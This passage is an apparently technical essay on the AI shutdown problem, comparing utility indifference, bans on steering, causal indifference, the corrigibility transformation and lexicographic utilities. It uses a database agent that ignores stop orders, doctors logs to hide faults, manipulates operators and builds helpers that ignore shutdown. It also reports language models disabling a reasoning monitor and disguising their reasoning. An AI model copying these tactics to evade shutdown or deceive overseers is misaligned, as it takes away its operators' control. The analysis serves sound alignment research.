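Such an agent may ignore a real order. Suppose that at half past eleven it starts deleting backups, and the operator tells it to stop. Under the safe policy it would have deleted nothing and the operator would have let it run, so the agent gets its bonus by carrying on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these agents can ignore an update that wouldn't have been made under the safe policy. This exception is especially bad for a shutdown button, because the agent disregards the orders it provokes by misbehaving.

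### Forbidding the agent to steer

Another remedy is to put "do not steer" in the top layer beside compliance, so that the agent gets its bonus only if it obeys and has not tried to influence the instruction. If the later instruction counts, rewriting the log is then worth 8.2 and leaving it alone is still worth 15. If the present instruction counts, the figures are 8.2 and 10.5. The agent leaves the log alone in both cases, provided the definition of steering covers rewriting it.

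If the definition doesn't cover, say, scheduling maintenance on the log viewer for noon, that act is worth 17.2 or 16.3, as rewriting the log was before the ban. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for manipulation on these grounds. The penalty leaves the agent with a motive to change what its programmers believe, and adds a motive to look for ways that fall outside the definition. They think running such a search is a mistake, even if the designers expect it to fail, and compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

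Defining steering as any change in the chance of a shutdown order requires a baseline to measure the change against. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. When they forbid all such influence, doing nothing is the only permitted behaviour in most of their examples.

The database agent would have the same problem. Suppose the operator would shut down an idle agent with probability 0.7 and a working one with probability 0.5. Doing its job then counts as steering, because it lowers the chance of shutdown. If the ban on manipulation has strict priority over the task, the agent must either sit idle or do its work and then manipulate the operator, by planting something odd in the log, to bring the probability back up to 0.7. Using "ordinary work" as the baseline avoids this, but then someone has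 to define ordinary work, and an honest warning about a failing disk would still count as steering because it makes a shutdown more likely.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue for removing an agent's motive to cause an effect instead of forbidding the effect. In their example, an agent hurries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long one is worth 1, but a person standing next to a river blocks the short path. The designers calculate the agent's reward as if that person stays where they are, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them in and takes the long path. If the person happens to fall in, the agent takes the short path.

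The designers didn't have to write a penalty for pushing people into rivers, but they did have to choose what to hold fixed. An agent with no motive to influence something can also still influence it by accident. In a simulated article recommender, this method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A database agent trained this way might still leave its operator uninformed, for instance by writing shorter logs to save time.

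A definition could also depend on how well the human decides when to request a shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a model in which the agent acts, the human may request a shutdown, and the agent acts again. They call the human "vigilant" if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse for them on average than stopping it. The agent does its task as well as it can under three constraints: it must obey, make sure the human is vigilant, and keep shutdown from leaving the human worse off than a neutral baseline. The last constraint stops it from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three will not leave the human below that baseline on average.

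This definition has the advantage of permitting honest warnings. But whether a human is vigilant depends on what is good for them, so the agent must know their true utility function to apply the constraint. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

They also write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use deception to avoid shutdown, but their definition of vigilance seems too weak to guarantee this. Suppose one run in ten has a hidden fault. Letting the agent continue is worth 10 to the operator if there is no fault and −50 if there is one, and shutting it down is worth 0. With an honest log, the operator stops only the faulty runs and gets 9 on average. If the agent instead makes every log look routine, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which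 is still better than stopping. An operator who never requests a shutdown is therefore vigilant by the definition, even though the agent has hidden every fault and reduced the operator's average from 9 to 4.

The designer could require the operator's decision to match the one they would make if they knew everything the agent knows. That would rule out the doctored logs, but it would also make the agent responsible for every relevant fact the operator lacks. The agent would then have to judge which facts are relevant.

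## Can compensating the agent remove the incentive to steer?

Forbidding an agent to steer requires a definition of steering. Utility indifference is meant to avoid this requirement by compensating the agent for being shut down, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button and gains nothing by changing the odds of a press. A fixed payoff of 10 achieved this for the database agent only until a disk failed or a second database appeared, so the compensation has to change with the utility the agent expects if no one presses the button.

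### Armstrong's detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. The AI's obvious first move is to seize the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up as highly as a successful revolt, it would have no reason to take that step, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

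The designers can't just give an explosion the same utility as a revolt, because they don't know what the AI would count as a revolt or how much it would value one. Armstrong's rule avoids this problem. For an event X, it groups the possible futures that share the same history up to X. Within each group, it shifts the utility of every future where X happens by the same amount, so that their average utility equals that of the futures where X doesn't happen. Armstrong proves that the probability of X then has no effect on the agent's decisions before X.

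Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement that would very probably set off the explosives. The agent can't change the probability of such an event or be certain of its result in advance. But an agent can influence a person's decision to press a button, and can sometimes make that decision certain.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their two-step model. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work and U_S the one for shutting down. The combined utility is

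U_N if nobody presses the button, and

U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E[U_N | no press; a] is the average of U_N over the cases where the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. This term of f is a bonus that makes up for the work the agent loses by shutting down. The term after the minus sign is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to get from U_S, so that shutdown doesn't become attractive in itself.

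Once somebody presses the button, the first action is in the past and f(a) is a constant, so the agent does what U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down. Before the press, the agent expects U_S + f(a) to average E[U_N | no press; a] in the cases where somebody presses. That is also its average in the cases where nobody does. The probability of a press therefore drops out, and the action is worth

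E[U_N | no press; a].

This is the basis of Theorem 4. The agent chooses its first action to maximize this number, so it won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press.

In the example with the log, suppose U_S gives the database agent 2 for shutting down and 0 for anything else.

| First action | Task value if nobody presses | Compensation | Utility if somebody presses | Expected utility |
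|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the log | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Corrupt records | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The agent leaves things alone no matter how much the other actions would change the chance of a shutdown. If a disk fails and the best it can achieve is 6, its compensation falls to 4, and leaving things alone still scores higher, 6 to 5. If it finds time to move a second database, for a total of 14, the compensation rises to 12, and leaving things alone scores higher, 14 to 13.

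The correction also helps when the agent expects to be shut down if it wipes the customer table. Under a fixed payoff of 10, wiping the table was worth as much to the agent as doing the job. With the correction, the agent's compensation reflects what its work would be worth if the table were wiped and nobody pressed the button. The agent therefore prefers to do the job as long as there is some chance that nobody presses the button.

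### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N that is certain nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues prove this in Theorem 5 and show why it is a problem.

In one example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average utility over the unpressed cases is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the compensation raises the agent's utility to 10.

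If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button when the coin landed heads, the agent would want to remove the arm. The same formula therefore gives the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad news and to prevent it after good news.

A coin and an arm are harmless, but the database agent could use the same method in its work. Suppose a shortcut has an even chance of moving both databases, worth 14, or wrecking the records, worth −100. Its expected value is −43, compared with 10 for the careful method. But if the agent first sets up a monitor that presses the button whenever the records are wrecked, the button stays unpressed only when the shortcut succeeds, so the agent values the shortcut at 14 and takes it.

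The monitor may not be necessary, because a good operator produces the same correlation. Suppose the operator presses the button only after a wreck. If they catch 90% of wrecks, the agent values the shortcut at (0.5 × 14 − 0.05 × 100) / 0.55, or about 3.6, and uses the careful method. If they catch 97%, the value rises to about 10.7, so better oversight leads the agent to take the shortcut.

Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent unable to reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

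### Helpers that don't stop

The compensation also removes the agent's reason to keep shutdown working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little time and computing power. Theorem 6 states that the agent will choose software that ignores the button if this scores even slightly higher under U_N, however low the result scores under U_S.

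Suppose the database agent can write a helper program that copies records. A helper that stops on command would lower the task value by 0.01, but with one that doesn't, a shutdown would have a U_S of −1,000.

| Helper | Task value if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Doesn't stop | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

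The compensation fully offsets the disaster, so the agent chooses the helper that doesn't stop. The same reasoning applies to changes in the agent's own code. Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S, which makes the compensation rise when an action makes shutdown go badly. If the agent instead evaluates the future using its present compensation, it will disapprove of its future self, which will use a recalculated amount.

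Soares and colleagues point out that this behaviour follows from one of their own requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N until somebody presses the button must prefer the helper that is better for U_N. If the designers want the agent to keep its helpers stoppable, they have to decide how much of its normal work it may sacrifice to do so. Letting it sacrifice all of that work would be a bad choice, since the agent might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

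### Indifference and sensible betting

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that part of the difficulty would survive a change of formula. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to some event:

- **Weak indifference:** if one action is better than another when the event happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.
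- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

The first condition stops the agent from giving up utility to change the probability of the event. The second makes it choose sensibly among options that don't affect that probability.

Audere's example is a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1, but the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender.

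| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sensible betting requires the agent to bet on Southland, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending the Southland bet to Southland, which is better by 0.1 whoever wins. If the courier goes to Southland, sensible betting requires a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer sending that bet to Northland, where sensible betting again requires a bet on Southland, so its preferences form a cycle.

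Audere shows that a similar problem exists for any utility function that doesn't give every outcome the same value. An agent without circular preferences must therefore sometimes break one of the two conditions. The formula of Soares and colleagues satisfies weak indifference, so it breaks the other. Suppose the agent cares about paperclips and can take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The bet can stay in a sealed box until long after the button matters, so that it doesn't affect whether anyone presses it. The agent accepts the bet even if a press is almost certain.

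Audere concludes that designers should look for agents that break one of the conditions in a clear and limited way. A commenter on the post doubted that the betting condition was desirable. In the commenter's example, an AI meant to raise human intelligence can either run careful studies or release a virus that works sooner and also makes people never want to shut the AI down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, so the betting condition favours the virus. As with the operator's hidden phone, two actions can leave a press equally likely even though only one of them interferes with it.

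### Holding the button still

Soares and colleagues compare the agent that builds the arm to someone who follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Once the arm is built, an unpressed button is excellent news about the coin, but building the arm doesn't affect the coin. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this and leave the details to later work.

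Counterfactual averages solve the coin problem. A conditional average includes only the cases where nobody pressed the button, while a counterfactual average is taken over what would happen if something outside the agent's control held the button still. The arm's pushing would then have no effect and the coin would still land tails half the time, so building the arm is worth at most 5. The shortcut is worth its true −43, however good the operator is.

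They don't solve the problem with helpers, because a counterfactual version of f still compensates the agent for the damage. The designer has to remove that compensation too. One way is to add U_N and U_S with fixed weights, such as 75% and 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. The helper that stops is then worth 0.75 × 9.99 + 0.25 × 2, or about 8, while the one that doesn't is worth −242.5.

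Fixed proportions alone aren't enough either. Arbital describes such an agent learning that an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. If the agent uses conditional averages, it takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits. A hit then becomes very unlikely in the cases where nobody presses the button, and the agent counts this as an improvement.

Combining fixed proportions with counterfactuals gives what Carey and Everitt call *causal indifference*, based on a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

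E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" means that something sets the button to that position, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Leaving the log alone is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and rewriting it is worth 9 + 2 = 11, so the agent has no reason to steer. It also prepares for shutdown, because the second term counts in full.

This agent still bets at the wrong odds, as Audere proved it must. With proportions of 75% and 25%, it would accept a bet that wins 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 2 if somebody does, even when a press is 99% likely. But it would refuse to risk a million paperclips to win one, provided that both utility functions count paperclips. Audere recommends looking for limited failures of this kind.

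Chris Olah and Taylor proposed a version in which the proportions match the actual probability that the button is pressed, given the agent's actions. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might still misjudge the real world, because it ignores the correlation between the button and everything else.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault in the database, and the operator presses the button if and only if there is one. A backup lowers the task value by 0.5 if the agent keeps running and is worth 10 if a shutdown interrupts a fault. The backup's expected gain is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. But an agent that imagines somebody setting the button doesn't treat a press as evidence of a fault, so it puts the chance of a fault during a shutdown at only 10%. It values the backup at 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35 and doesn't make one, because it prepares for shutdowns without considering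 the circumstances in which people order them.

### Compensation at the moment of the press

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps the compensation but calculates it from the state of the world when somebody presses the button. If that state is x, the compensation is

V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward function could achieve from x onwards, and V_S(x) is what one with the shutdown reward function could achieve. If the coin has already landed tails, V_N(x) is zero, so pressing the button earns the agent nothing.

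Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. The agent can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns it a reward of 2 at first, and an electric car earns it 1. After six steps, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button that changes the reward for one to −2. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars in a step and spend the rest of its effort lobbying to get the button pressed earlier or later.

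Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it delayed the press for the whole life of the factory. With compensation, it built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars. It did this at every level of influence tested, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

Holtman also proves that the agent will protect its shutdown reward function from changes that would alter its behaviour, as long as there is some chance of a press. This works because V_S(x) describes an agent whose shutdown function is intact. Suppose such an agent can achieve 20 after a press and a normal agent can achieve 100. If the real agent's shutdown function is also intact, it gets 20 + 100 − 20 = 100. If it has damaged that function and can achieve only 5, the compensation is still 100 − 20, so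 it gets 5 + 100 − 20 = 85.

The compensation does cover the loss of equipment, because that loss lowers V_S(x) too. In one simulation, a process was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could have prevented this at step 3 by building one petrol car fewer, but it didn't. It was also indifferent between a second assembly line that would stop on command and one that wouldn't.

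Holtman's fix is a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent with the shutdown function could achieve less than a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent protected its electric car production and chose the assembly line that would stop after the button press. But the penalty covers only what the shutdown function measures, which is finished cars, so a helper that kept making petrol engines after the button press would not trigger it. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer controllable helpers anyway, because plans change, but offers no proof.

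The compensated agent also wastes effort on a future it knows won't happen. When Holtman let it stop production in the sixth step to improve the petrol assembly line, it did so even though the button press came before it could use the improvement. It did this because the compensation included the utility of the petrol cars it would have built without the press.

The proofs assume that the agent's surroundings don't give it a reason to change its reward function. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its compensation rule. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. But Holtman warns that an agent with too large a penalty might devote a lot of resources to guarding against meteorites, or give in to barely credible threats.

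The proofs also assume that the agent's reward function doesn't affect how the world responds to it. If this assumption is false, the agent has a reason to build a device that sabotages electric car production whenever it detects an agent with the pure shutdown function. The device never affects the real agent, which has the combined function, but it lowers V_S(x) and so raises the compensation. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and constructs a more complicated correction to remove it.

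### When interference is profitable

An agent that gains nothing from changing the chance that its shutdown button is pressed may still have another reason to interfere with the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a tiny difference can matter a lot. In Carey's game, an AI system has a 10% chance of having a reward function with a sign error. In half of those cases, the error leads it to do something that leaves the human worse off by 50, unless the human can shut it down first. The system has to obey a shutdown order, and its reward for shutting down equals the reward it would have expected from continuing. But it can take a route that avoids the place where the human can give that order.

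If the detour gives the system slightly less utility than the normal route, the system doesn't take it. The human can then stop a faulty system and gets an average payoff of 0.9 from the game. If the detour gives slightly more utility, the system takes it, and the human's average payoff is negative whatever they do. Carey points out that this second case is no less realistic, because the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

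Making the system exactly indifferent often leaves its choice undefined. It could let the human break ties, but it would be indifferent whenever it had the option of shutting down, so it would constantly ask for instructions.

Holtman's simulations show the same pattern. When pressing or disabling the button reduced car production in that step by 1%, the agent did neither. When it made no difference, the agent might do either or leave the button alone, and when it raised production by 1%, the agent always did one or the other. Holtman proposes making interference take a lot of resources. For example, the agent could need a constant supply of cryptographically signed messages to keep working, so that disabling the button would mean stealing or cracking a key. This works only if the agent doesn't find a way to do that with few resources.

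Carey and Everitt state what else has to be true for compensation to work. They prove that utility indifference gives an agent that obeys the shutdown requests it actually receives and leaves the human no worse off than a neutral baseline on average, under four conditions:

1. Pursuing the normal task as if no request will come leaves the human vigilant, in their sense of requesting shutdown whenever it is needed.
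2. Whatever the agent did first in pursuit of that task, it can still obey.
3. Every instruction has some chance of being given, whatever the agent does.
4. Shutting down never leaves the human below the baseline on average.

Condition 2 excludes, by assumption, helpers that don't stop. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient course of action exist, and it produces an agent that would obey even requests it never expects to receive. But both methods work only if the agent's pursuit of its task leaves the human vigilant, and neither formula ensures this.

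In the counterexample, a human is equally likely to want the agent on or off. If the agent doesn't interfere, the human asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. Manipulating the human earns the agent extra reward, but the human may then fail to ask. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human and then obey whatever instruction results. The human ends up with −1/4 on average, worse than if the agent had shut down.

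The database agent could do this without any interest in its survival. If a log that leaves out errors saves enough time to raise the task value by 0.1, an indifferent agent will write it. Compensation removes avoiding shutdown as a motive for deceiving the operator, but the agent will still deceive them to save time.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) avoids calculating how much to compensate the agent for shutdown. It first lets the agent refuse, without penalty, any shutdown or change of goal that its operators request through an approved channel, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent the request. It then rewards each action according to how well the agent's original goal would do if the agent took that action and refused, whether or not it actually refuses. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting.

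Here is the example with the log again, with a bonus of 0.1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the log alone and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the log alone and accept | 6 | 10.1 |
| Rewrite the log and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Rewrite the log and accept | 8.2 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent leaves the log alone and accepts shutdown. The compliance bonus had to be larger than 8 in the earlier design, but here it can be as small as the designer likes, because work lost to a shutdown doesn't count toward the agent's reward. The coin problem doesn't arise either, because the coin would still land tails half the time if the agent built the arm and refused to shut down.

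The agent must also be myopic, caring only about the reward for its current action. It receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Long-term consequences matter only because a prediction of them determines the reward. Strictly speaking, this agent ranks choices instead of outcomes, so the method changes the original problem. Hudson proves that this is unavoidable for any agent that has a rich enough set of actions and doesn't mind being interrupted partway through one.

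Hudson proves that the transformed agent has no incentive to avoid updates and performs as well as the original until the first request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake. The claim about performance also assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. The method requires that other ways of blocking requests leave the agent at least slightly worse off, so Carey's profitable detour remains a problem. Hudson also adds a penalty for creating helpers that resist updates. The penalty must be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent's actions can have, and the designer must know which actions create such helpers.

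In a gridworld experiment, agents had to reach a goal by crossing squares that might shut them down. They were supposed to disable an unapproved shutdown channel but leave the approved one working. Agents trained with the transformation did this at a high rate, while those trained with ordinary rewards, with extra rewards for accepting updates, or with a built-in rule to accept them almost never did. In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision led to an update. A large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation overall, but agents trained with that reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and sought out supervised fruit to get updated.

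Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. He warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When Hudson gave them the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1.0%. The rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

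These models received the transformed goal as an instruction, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would give models that goal. They still cheated 92.2% of the time, but they left the monitor running, and it detected nearly all of the cheating.

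## How much must compliance outweigh the task?

Hudson's bonus for accepting shutdown can be tiny. Benavoli and colleagues' compliance bonus, γ, must exceed anything the agent could gain on its task by disobeying, so how large it must be depends on how much work the agent has.

### More work needs a larger bonus

A compliance bonus of 9 was enough for an agent moving one database, worth 10 if fully moved and 2 if half moved. But an agent might have three such databases to move, and the operator might order a shutdown when all three are half moved. If the agent blocks the shutdown and finishes, it gets 3 × 10 = 30. If it complies, it gets 3 × 2 + 9 = 15, so it blocks the shutdown.

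The agent also disobeys an instruction to keep running, for the same reason. If it is stuck on all three databases, obeying is worth 15, while shutting down so that engineers can finish the move is worth 30.

Benavoli and colleagues take the number three from their simplified version of Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment. With k databases, the best possible total is 10k and the worst is 2k, so the bonus has to exceed 8k.

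| Databases | Best total from blocking | Worst total from complying, before the bonus | The bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The designer could choose an enormous bonus at the start. A bonus of a million is enough if there are fewer than 125,000 databases, but it fails if the agent ends up with more work than that, or with a single job of comparable value.

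Letting the bonus grow with the workload has a drawback that Benavoli and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose the bonus is always 8k + 1. An agent that finishes three databases and complies gets 30 + 25 = 55. If it also takes on a fourth database and leaves it half moved, it gets 32 + 33 = 65. Only 2 of the extra 10 units come from work, and the other 8 come from the larger bonus. An agent that can assign itself jobs would therefore take on jobs it can't finish.

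### Why an infinite bonus fails

An infinite bonus would be large enough for any workload, but it would leave the agent with no reason to do its task. Suppose the operator tells the agent to keep running. Moving all the records is worth 10 + ∞, and moving half of them is worth 2 + ∞. Both sums equal ∞, so the agent would obey but have no preference between moving all the records, half of them, or none.

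Outcomes in which the agent disobeys keep their ordinary values of 2 and 10, so it would care about the state of the records only if it was already disobeying.

Benavoli and colleagues think this dilemma is why it is hard to design an agent that is both useful and willing to shut down. Some workload will outweigh any fixed finite bonus, and an infinite bonus removes the agent's reason to work.

### Putting compliance first in a list

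Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which gives each outcome a list of numbers, [u₁, u₂, ..., u_d], instead of a single number. Outcome x is better than outcome y if

u₁(x) > u₁(y), or

u₁(x) = u₁(y) and u₂(x) > u₂(y),

and so on down the list. A later number counts only if all the earlier ones are tied. Dictionaries order words this way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, even though its second letter is the last in the alphabet.

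For the shutdown problem, the list needs only two numbers, [c, v(x)], where c is 1 if the agent complies and 0 if it doesn't, and v(x) is the task value. Benavoli and colleagues state in Proposition 7 that this list ranks outcomes in the same order as the utility with the compliance bonus. They don't print a proof, but it is short and requires the bonus γ to be larger than m, the difference between the best and worst task values.

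Take any two outcomes, with task results x and y.

- If the agent complies in both or in neither, the bonus makes no difference, and the utilities differ by v(x) − v(y). In the list, the compliance scores are tied, so the task value decides there too.
- If the agent complies only in the outcome with x, the utilities differ by γ + v(x) − v(y). Since v(y) can't exceed v(x) by more than m, this difference is at least γ − m, which is positive. The outcome with x therefore comes first under the bonus, and it also comes first in the list because its compliance score is higher.

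The two rankings therefore agree on every pair as long as the bonus is large enough. With three databases and a bonus of 9, the agent ranked blocking above complying, by 30 to 15. The lists for the same case are [0, 30] for blocking and [1, 6] for complying, so complying ranks higher because its first entry is larger. With 100 databases the lists are [0, 1,000] and [1, 200], and complying still ranks higher, so a designer who uses lists doesn't have to know how much work the agent will have.

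Unlike an infinite bonus, the list also preserves the agent's reason to work. If the operator tells the agent to keep running, finishing all three databases gives [1, 30], which beats [1, 6]. If the operator orders a shutdown but leaves enough time to finish one database, finishing it gives [1, 14], which also beats [1, 6].

Benavoli and colleagues suggest longer lists for language models. The strictest rules, such as complying with shutdown, would come first, followed by general principles in the developer's instructions and then the user's requests. They borrow the idea from ethics, where one requirement has *lexical priority* over another if people must uphold it no matter how often that means violating the other.

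This definition weighs compliance against the task, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one act of compliance against another. Suppose the compliance score counts the instructions the agent obeys. The agent then blocks today's shutdown order, because staying on lets it obey 300 more instructions over the following year. The designer can avoid this by instead counting the instructions the agent *disobeys*, because an agent that shuts down today disobeys none. Even then, the agent would disobey one order if this saved it from disobeying two others.

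Strict priority also means the agent shuts down no matter how this affects its task. An autopilot that shut down over the Atlantic would be dangerous if nobody else could fly the plane. Benavoli and colleagues make the people around the system responsible for ensuring that a qualified pilot can take over or that the machine can reach a safe state without one.

### The axiom that strict priority breaks

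In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions under which a single utility function describes an agent's preferences between gambles. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses them to show what strict priority changes. Two of the conditions, Completeness and Transitivity, also appear in Thornley's theorems. Another, Independence, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

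The remaining condition is the Archimedean axiom, also called continuity. Under this axiom, if p is better than q, and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989, *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*).

An agent with a compliance bonus of 9 satisfies this condition. Suppose its operator has told it to keep running, and consider three outcomes:

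- p: it keeps running and moves all the records, worth 19.
- q: it keeps running and moves half of them, worth 11.
- r: it shuts down with half of them moved, worth 2.

A gamble that gives p with probability α is worth 19α + 2(1 − α). This equals 11 when α is 9/17, or about 53%.

With the list, no value of α makes the gamble exactly as good as q. The gamble's expected compliance score is α, while q's is 1, so the gamble is worse than q whenever α is below 1. When α is 1, the gamble is p, which is better than q. Shakerinava and colleagues use the same argument to show that any "infinitely bad" outcome violates the axiom.

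The agent still satisfies the other three conditions. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that any agent that satisfies them can be described by a list of expected utilities compared in order. Blume and colleagues add that with n possible outcomes, the list needs at most n − 1 numbers.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the layers of the list from the gaps between outcomes. Two gaps belong to the same layer if enough of the smaller one can make up for the larger. For example, enough small improvements to the records can make up for one large loss of records. But no improvement to the records can make up for disobeying an order, so the gap between obeying and disobeying belongs to a higher layer.

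Giving up the Archimedean axiom need not make an agent irrational. Blume and colleagues report an argument that theorists may have adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. They give the example of an investor who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and considers expected wealth only when choosing between investments with the same chance of bankruptcy.

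An agent that plans alone loses little by having a lexicographic utility. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, such an agent always has a plan that is best from every starting point and makes no random choices. An agent that maximises one goal subject to a limit on another, such as a cap on its expected number of violations, may have no such plan.

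The loss is greater in games against an opponent. Fishburn shows in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* that when players have such utilities, even a finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss may have no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone). One or both players may also lack a strategy that does best in the worst case. This could matter for an agent defending a database against an attacker.

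### When one number is still enough

The list is not always necessary. If there are finitely many outcomes and no uncertainty, a designer can rank them from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever principle produced the ranking.

A single number can work even if the workload has no limit. Let t be the total task value, which is never negative here, and let c again be 1 for complying and 0 for disobeying. Then

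c + t / (1 + t)

ranks outcomes in the same order as the list. The fraction grows with t but always stays below 1, so no amount of work can make up for disobeying. Complying with three half-moved databases is worth 1 + 6/7, or about 1.86. Blocking the shutdown and finishing all three is worth 30/31, or about 0.97.

This formula makes the agent risk-averse in its work. Suppose it can choose between a guaranteed total of 6 and an even chance of 2 or 30. The gamble averages 16, but its utility under the formula is about 0.82, compared with 0.86 for the guaranteed 6. The agent therefore turns down a gamble that its operators would probably want it to take.

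If compliance can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on how quickly the agent stops, no fixed weight is large enough to make compliance always take priority over the task. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking of this kind, which compares outcomes by compliance first and uses task performance only to break ties.

To see why, suppose there were such a function. It would assign each compliance score a range of utilities, from the worst task result to the best. These ranges could not overlap, because a higher compliance score must always give higher utility, whatever the task result. Every range would contain at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each compliance score would have a fraction of its own. But there are more compliance scores between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function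 can exist.

A graded score would also work badly in a list. Exact ties would be rare, so the agent would almost never consider its task. It would choose to stop a thousandth of a second sooner over leaving every database in good order. The deadline suggested earlier avoids this because all ways of stopping in time tie, and the task value decides between them.

### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi calls the weighted sum of five scores lexicographic, although the agent never compares lists of scores. In the one-round game, the agent first sends the human a message. It then either acts, which disables the off-switch, or waits, which lets the human approve or refuse the action. The last column below gives one possible set of weights.

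| Score | How the agent earns or loses it | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off | −1 or 1 | α₁ = 73 |
| Switch access | Loses points for changing the chance that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 43 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | α₃ = 42 |
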